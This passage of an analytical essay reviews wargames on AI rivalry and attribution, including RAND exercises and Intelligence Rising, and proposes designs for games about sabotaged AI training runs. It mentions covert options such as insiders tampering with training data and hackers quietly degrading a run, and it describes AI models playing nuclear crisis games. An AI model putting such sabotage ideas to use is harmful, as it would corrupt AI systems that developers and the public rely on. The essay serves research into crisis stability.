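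RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) is another game in which players may not know whether anyone acted. National security officials, emergency managers and infrastructure companies deal with disruptions at home during a war over Taiwan. Hackers target banks, shipping stops at some ports, and the electric grid comes under attack. In a video about the game released in November 2026, RAND researcher Ian Mitch says it may be unclear whether disruptions are "caused or coincidental", and who is responsible.

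In an ordinary American disaster, local and state agencies respond first and the federal government helps if they can't cope. Mitch points out that this puts the country at a disadvantage if the disruptions are part of a foreign attack, because the federal government may wait too long to step in. He recommends deciding in advance what federal agencies are allowed to do. A stalled training run raises a similar problem, since a company would normally handle a technical fault itself and might not call the government until it had ruled one out.

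*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a two-hour game that RAND ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Players faced a Chinese information campaign that exploited Americans' anger about job losses and fears about AI safety, followed by physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart.

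More than one party might be responsible for an attack on a data center in such a crisis. If an American set fire to the building after reading Chinese propaganda, the police could identify the arsonist within a day and still not know how responsible Beijing was. The players therefore had to deal with a lack of evidence and also decide how much foreign involvement would turn a domestic crime into an attack by another country.

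### Games in which players can act in secret

Exercises in which players advise an American president after an attack can show how a victim might respond, but not how often people would choose a hidden act if they had the chance, or whom they would use it against. Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, lets players act covertly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what the game's facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

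Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can keep its actions or its research split secret, in which case the facilitator works out the results in private. Each team's scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power help determine whether its actions succeed.

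The players often acted in secret. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. In a typical example, the Chinese team secretly broke into an American company to watch its research and copy the results. In another, the American government and Microsoft together attacked a secret project at the Chinese company Tencent. Teams also used older methods, such as bribing a rival's researchers. Most teams acted underhandedly in private while publicly criticizing others for unethical behavior.

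In the few games where teams agreed on a treaty to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it was complying. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity was cheating. Facilitators made cheating harder when teams had put more effort into verification.

This is very different from RAND's Central Front Exercise of the 1960s, where the rules allowed covert moves but Averch and Lavin described none. Two-year turns give a slow operation time to work, and a score for cyber power reminds players that they can use it. The topic was also different, and many of the players worked in AI or were training to. The contrast fits the view that the format of the old games discouraged hidden acts, but it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

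Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that military build-ups could be less destabilizing than build-ups of cyber power. They suggest that this could be because armies grow in public, while a team can often increase its cyber power in secret. If so, this directly supports the idea that hidden moves make a crisis more dangerous. But they also point out that players seemed to regard a cyberattack as a lesser violation of international norms than a military attack, so teams might have used cyber power more often simply because it felt more acceptable.

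Hidden theft and open force were often connected. A team that was behind in the race sometimes discovered a rival's project through spying or published research, then attacked to stop the rival from finishing first. In a few games, teams used nuclear weapons. Stealing the leader's secrets on the last turn could also bring several teams level at once, which often made the situation less stable.

All of these observations come from three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that their design and their decisions during play may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and otherwise relied on memory and reports to clients. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk.

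The game also reveals little about attribution. None of the twelve recurring patterns the facilitators identified involves a team trying to work out who had attacked it or blaming the wrong rival. The facilitator knows who took every secret action. It would be useful to know how often the victims of theft correctly guessed who was responsible, and what they did when they were wrong.

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a newer RAND game about when competitors might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow each other's AI programs. The game also covers how their beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they will take. RAND describes the results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too soon to treat them as evidence about how governments would behave.

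The exercises with enough public detail to compare differ in what they let players do:

| Exercise | Games | What players didn't know | Could players act in secret against each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Who had attacked, until the second turn | No; everyone advised the American president |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Whether China had ordered the cyberattacks | No, though players proposed sabotage and theft |
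| CSIS cyber games | 3 | How far to trust the evidence, except in the Iran game | No |
| IST simulation | 1 | Whether an incident was an accident, and whether foreigners were involved | Some played China, but the institute's account mentions no secret moves |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | What other teams were doing in secret | Yes |

A sabotaged training run involves both a secret attacker and a victim trying to identify them. Games about victims provide little evidence about attackers, and only one game with secret attackers is well documented. That game provides little evidence about how victims identify attackers.

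### The same crisis with and without a known author

None of these exercises compared a known attacker with an unknown one in an otherwise identical crisis. Robot Insurgency comes close, because the players first face an unknown attacker and then learn who it was. But by then a week has passed, the crisis is much worse, and the attacker turns out to be one that nobody can negotiate with. Any of these changes could explain why players wanted something different in the second turn.

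In Hedgecock and Sukin's survey, still the best evidence on that comparison, doubt about who attacked reduced support for retaliation. The CSIS games also support this finding. But the survey's respondents were members of the public giving their own opinions, and a cabinet may behave differently after an hour of argument, with voters demanding action and allies asking for proof.

Even a well-designed comparison would need many games. Suppose groups retaliate half the time whether or not they know who attacked them. If researchers ran four games of each kind, chance alone would produce a difference of two or more retaliations in 29% of experiments. They might then conclude that uncertainty makes governments cautious, or reckless, when it had no effect.

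Small changes in a game's rules can matter as much as the question under study. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The researchers admit that a few runs of each version can't establish the cause, and say that small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming.

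The choice of players could affect what groups believe about an unknown attacker. RAND invited officials whose work involved AI or national security, and some who had shown an interest in AI. People who already think about rogue AI may take it more seriously as an explanation than a typical cabinet would, and people who have spent years on China may take it less seriously. Robot Insurgency had only four groups, each with a different mix of players, so nobody can tell how much this mattered.

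Players also know that they are in a game and that someone wrote the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, they learned the culprit's identity in the second turn, within two hours of the start. Players who expect to learn this in the next briefing have good reason to wait, which may partly explain the caution in such games. Iran's officials could not count on being told who was responsible while Stuxnet was damaging their centrifuges.

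## How can a game represent acts that may have no known author?

A game can include a stalled training run whose cause the players never learn. The designers have to settle the cause before play or leave it to chance, hide it from everyone who talks to the players, and decide what evidence each team gets and when. Most of these choices have a drawback, usually that they require extra staff or try the players' patience.

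### A record of the truth

Control should keep two sets of records. One lists who ordered what, whether it worked, and which failures nobody caused. The other lists what Control has told each team, and when. Control enters a stalled run in both, but gives its cause only in the first.

*Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes wargames from 2004 to 2006 in which a control cell briefed Blue and Red separately. Each side got only the partial information about its enemy that its own intelligence could realistically have given it. But those games were battles, so both sides at least knew who the enemy was.

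A written record also limits what Control can do later. In RAND's South Flank game, Control decided how a third country would behave after hearing what the teams had inferred about it. If the cause of a stall is written down before the teams start guessing, Control can't make the most interesting guess come true or change the cause to rescue a dull game. That may be too serious a drawback in an exercise meant to train officials. A researcher has to accept it, because otherwise nobody can say afterwards which team guessed right.

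### Failures that nobody caused

Some of the stalls should be accidents, and dice should decide which ones. If the umpires choose, players will try to guess which cause the umpires would find instructive, and they will mostly guess sabotage because few people would design a crisis game around a faulty chip. Accidents are also realistic enough to include, since RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world as AI systems spread.

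Some experienced designers would object to random faults. In *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, Lytwyn (2017) wants Control to work only with what the teams give it, because outside events can distract players and make the analysis harder. Lakkaraju and Reddie describe SIGNAL, an experimental game with no umpire and few actions that depend on chance, which gives the researchers more control.

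Outside events are most harmful when an umpire uses them to steer the game. Designers can prevent this by drawing faults in advance at fixed odds. Chance makes games harder to compare, but designers can draw the faults once and use the same ones in every version. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of AI agents defending a perimeter, used this method. Matched runs had the same starting positions and communication failures, and diverged only once the AI models gave different answers.

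If chance decides whether a run stalls, and only one in five does, most groups of busy officials will have nothing to discuss. Control can instead make every run stall and draw only the cause at random.

### Secret orders, silence and false claims

Each team needs one order form that only Control sees and another for public statements. The team can leave the public form blank or use it to deny an act, accuse someone, or claim credit for something it never ordered.

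Lytwyn recommends that teams write down the intent of each action and that the opposing team then say how it perceived the action. After a hidden act, Control has to ask the victim what it thinks happened and whether anyone was trying to tell it something. Comparing the two sides' accounts would show whether the act sent any message.

RAND's players in the 1960s were free to act covertly but apparently seldom did, partly because small teams write orders about what they know. A menu of covert operations would help. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the source of the MAIM proposal, offers some candidates, such as insiders who tamper with training data and hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Control would give each operation a cost, a delay and a chance of success. But a player who reads "bribe an engineer" on a menu may do it when he would otherwise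 have sent a diplomat, so the menu should also list overt options and leave space for the team's own.

Players in a short game have too little reason to avoid lying. A government that falsely denies an attack may want to be believed next year, but a team that disbands when the game ends doesn't need to protect its credibility. Playing several rounds against the same opponent would help a little.

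### Evidence that comes late and is sometimes wrong

Control should release evidence about the author in stages. The first document might be an engineer's note that the run has stopped. An intelligence agency might then give a low-confidence judgment, which a later report may contradict.

Some reports should be wrong, at a rate that matches their stated confidence. If Control labels a set of reports "70% confident", about seven in ten should be right over the whole series. Control should also state in each report whether the figure already takes the political situation into account. Otherwise teams will add their own suspicion of the rival and count it twice.

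Nobody knows what the real error rates would be. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) traces much of the uncertainty in cyber games to the subject's turbulence and segmented knowledge. A designer of a sabotage game will face both problems, because most of the people who know how often such operations succeed can't say, and the rate may be different next year. The designer can at least run the game with two sets of odds and check whether the teams behave differently.

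Some evidence should arrive only after decisions are due. Players who expect to learn the culprit in the next briefing will wait for it, so Control should tell them at the start that some evidence will come too late and some will never come. Waiting should also put players at a disadvantage, such as a technical lead that shrinks every week. But if designers make the disadvantage too large, they effectively force players to act without waiting.

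### Briefers who don't know the answer

A facilitator who knows that Red committed the act may reveal this by lingering on certain questions. An expert who answers the players' questions, as in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise, could also reveal it by accident. In a game about an unknown author, both should know only what is on their own team's sheet. One umpire, who never enters the team rooms, can keep the record of what actually happened.

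Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, gives another reason not to tell facilitators who was responsible. The game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor frequently try to influence a game's design, even during play. A sponsor who wants more money for defenses against China can't get a facilitator to hint at who was responsible if the facilitator doesn't know. The sponsor could still press the umpire, but then only one person needs protection from that pressure instead of ten.

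The drawback is that a briefer who doesn't know the answer can't improvise. If a player asks whether the logs showed an unfamiliar login, the question has to go to the umpire in writing. The reply might take ten minutes, which is still less time than a real minister would wait for an answer from a data center.

### One round from order to estimate

Suppose Blue and Red are each training a large model. As in the earlier invented crisis, each run has a 20% chance of being sabotaged, and unexplained stalls occur in 60% of sabotaged runs and 20% of others. Each team's only suspect is the other team. Control also issues intelligence reports on stalled runs, blaming the rival in 60% of reports on sabotaged runs and 15% of reports on others.

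Red's team secretly orders sabotage of Blue's run. The umpire draws a number to decide whether the sabotage works, and it does, so Blue's run stops. He then draws for Red's run, which nobody has sabotaged, and it stops too. Each team learns only that its own run has stopped.

At those odds, 100 runs produce 12 stalls from sabotage and 16 by accident, so each team should think there is a 43% chance that the other is guilty. Blue privately asks Red whether it sabotaged the run, and Red denies it. If guilty governments lie 95% of the time, the denial lowers Blue's estimate only to 42%. Blue decides to repair the run and keep investigating.

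Red doesn't ask Blue anything, because it doesn't want to reveal that its run is in trouble. Before it decides, it receives a report that wrongly blames Blue. Such a report would follow 7.2 of the 12 sabotaged stalls and 2.4 of the 16 accidental ones, so Red's estimate of the chance of sabotage rises to 75%. Red's players also know that they have just given Blue a reason to attack, which may make them more certain. They order an open cyberattack on Blue's data centers.

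Both teams hand in their orders. Only then does Blue get its report, which correctly blames Red.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Why its run stalled | Red sabotaged it | Random fault |
| Evidence before its decision | Red's denial | Report blaming Blue |
| Estimate that the other did it, at the decision | 42% | 75% |
| Decision | Repair and investigate | Open cyberattack |
| Evidence after its decision | Report blaming Red | None |
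| Estimate at the end | 74% | 75% |

Each team ends the round about three-quarters sure that the other sabotaged it, and only Blue is right. Blue will learn from its next update that Red has attacked in revenge for sabotage Blue never committed, and will probably take this reason for a pretext. If Red's report had cleared Blue, as 85% of reports on accidents do, Red's estimate that Blue was responsible would have fallen to 26%, and Red might well have held back. The outcome depended on a single random draw, so one game of this kind proves very little.

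The estimates in the table are what a perfect reasoner who knew the odds would believe. Real players don't know the odds, and their written guesses will differ. A team that writes 95% when the evidence supports 75% is overconfident even if its suspect is guilty.

### Changing only what the players know about the author

To find out whether hidden authorship changes behavior, researchers can run the same scenario in two versions. In the open version, Blue learns at once that Red stalled Blue's run, and Red admits it. In the hidden version, Blue doesn't know who caused the stall. Everything else stays the same, including how the run stalls, the damage, the deadline and the list of possible responses. However, according to the Project on Nuclear Gaming, few games split players into treatment and control groups, and games often differ in how the organizers present them and in what the umpires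 do.

Control can play Red from a script so that every Blue team faces the same crisis, whereas a live Red team would act differently in each game. But a scripted Red never takes mistaken revenge, so a researcher who wants to study it needs live opponents.

Before a team decides anything, each player should privately write down the chance that each suspect acted, and the chance that nobody did. The team should then agree on its own estimates. Without these estimates, a researcher who sees restraint can't tell whether the players doubted Red's guilt or thought that a stalled run wasn't worth a conflict. Asking for estimates may itself make players think harder about who acted, so some teams should play without giving them, for comparison.

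The designers also have to choose between real and invented countries. The International Crisis War Game, which dealt with cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, used invented ones. *Wargames as Data* (2023) defends that choice because players tend to caricature scenarios that resemble the real world. But a cabinet facing a stalled run will already be suspicious of China, and that may determine whether it blames China. Real countries seem better for this purpose, provided that the players record their suspicions before the crisis starts.

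#### How many teams?

Suppose 20 teams play each version, and 14 (70%) retaliate in the open version but only 6 (30%) in the hidden one, a gap of 40 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 14.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 28 points. The true gap could be from about 12 to 68 points. That would be good evidence that visibility affects retaliation, but the size of the effect would remain uncertain. Halving the margin would take four times as many teams.

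Four runs are too few to estimate a rate. If two of four teams retaliate, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 93%. A team of five counts as one observation, because its members argue in one room and reach one decision.

Finding 40 teams of experts is hard but possible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports on a US–China crisis game with 214 experts in 48 teams, which the researchers randomly assigned to one of four versions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a single scenario, an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in total, enough for 23 teams of five. The wargames in *Validation of Information Fusion* took 90 to 150 minutes each, and the staff ran two or three a day. At that pace, 40 games would take three or four weeks.

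AI models could play thousands of games at little cost, but more runs wouldn't settle the question. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) points out that researchers using AI participants can make any real difference look as statistically significant as they like by generating more runs. They would then have a very precise measurement of how a model behaves. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for calibrating AI players before relying on them. Until then, their best use is probably to test the scenario for mistakes before the officials arrive.

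#### RAND's rerun crises

RAND worked on a similar method at the end of the Cold War. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) asked whether games, which people had mainly used for training, could test hypotheses about crises. They needed a way to record the play for later analysis, and a design that let them change a key variable and "rerun" the game. Kahan, Jones and Darilek (1985), in *A Design for War Prevention Games*, had already proposed a game that would draw on databases to refine hypotheses about superpower crises.

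Niblack and Kanter described their hypotheses as tentative, so their experiment is more useful as a precedent for the method than for its findings. A rerun in which players don't know who committed the act would also need new players each time, because people who learned in the first game that Red was responsible would suspect Red in the second.

### Players who freeze or feel cheated

Players may be unable to decide anything when they don't know who acted, or whether anyone did. This still counts as a result, because a real cabinet might do the same. The control team should set a deadline and record a failure to decide separately from a decision to wait. If most player teams can't decide even when they know who acted, the scenario is probably at fault.

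Senior people who give up a day to solve a crisis may also resent learning that a broken cable caused it. *Wargames as Data* describes a trade-off between a game's value for analysis, its realism and how engaging it is to play, and misleading reports make a game somewhat less engaging. Control can reduce the resentment by warning players beforehand that reports may be wrong and that some failures have no author. It can also show them the full record at the end, but they may then tell colleagues who have yet to play. In a long series, it may be better to discuss the decisions on the day of each game and send everyone the full record after the last one.

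Time is a harder problem. RAND's two-hour exercises are short enough for busy officials, but they leave no room for an investigation that takes months. One solution is the path game, which Resnick describes as a way to study the long-range effects of present decisions by greatly compressing time between moves. Another is Lytwyn's practice of having teams write branch plans, which state in advance what they will do if something specific happens. Blue could write one plan to follow if investigators confirm Red's guilt within a month and another to follow if they clear Red, though people may not do what they planned.

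Longer games allow suspicion to grow at a more natural pace. MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* describes Crisis 2030, a two-day game in 2025 with 30 participants in four teams, one of which represented private companies. A company team would suit a stalled run, because the developer would have to decide how much to tell its own government. But 40 games of that size would need 1,200 people, so short games are the practical way to measure how often teams retaliate. A few long games could show how teams come to suspect someone.

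Visible moves still matter once a hidden dispute becomes public. Governments may then impose sanctions, mobilize or strike, and the other side has to work out why. Red's cyberattack in the worked round is open, yet Blue will misread it because it doesn't know that Red's run stalled too. A game that stops when the victim names a suspect would leave out such misreadings, so play should continue for at least one more round, with the teams seeing and answering each other's open moves.

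### What to keep from the Cold War format

Much of the old format suits hidden acts well. Separate rooms and written orders let Control keep what happened apart from what each team hears. The moves were written on colored paper, which left a record that researchers can still read sixty years later. The closing critique is also worth keeping, because players learn there how badly they misread each other.

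RAND's "nature" team already introduced events that no player had ordered. With only a small change, it could use dice instead of its own judgment to do this. The game should also drop the old limits on communication, because teams that can send only formal notes cannot admit an act in confidence or use an agent whom they can later disown.

Jumps in the calendar are useful too, because they give a slow operation time to work. But the umpires should set the jumps before play begins, so that they can't use one to push reluctant players toward a fight, as the umpires did at Endicott House.
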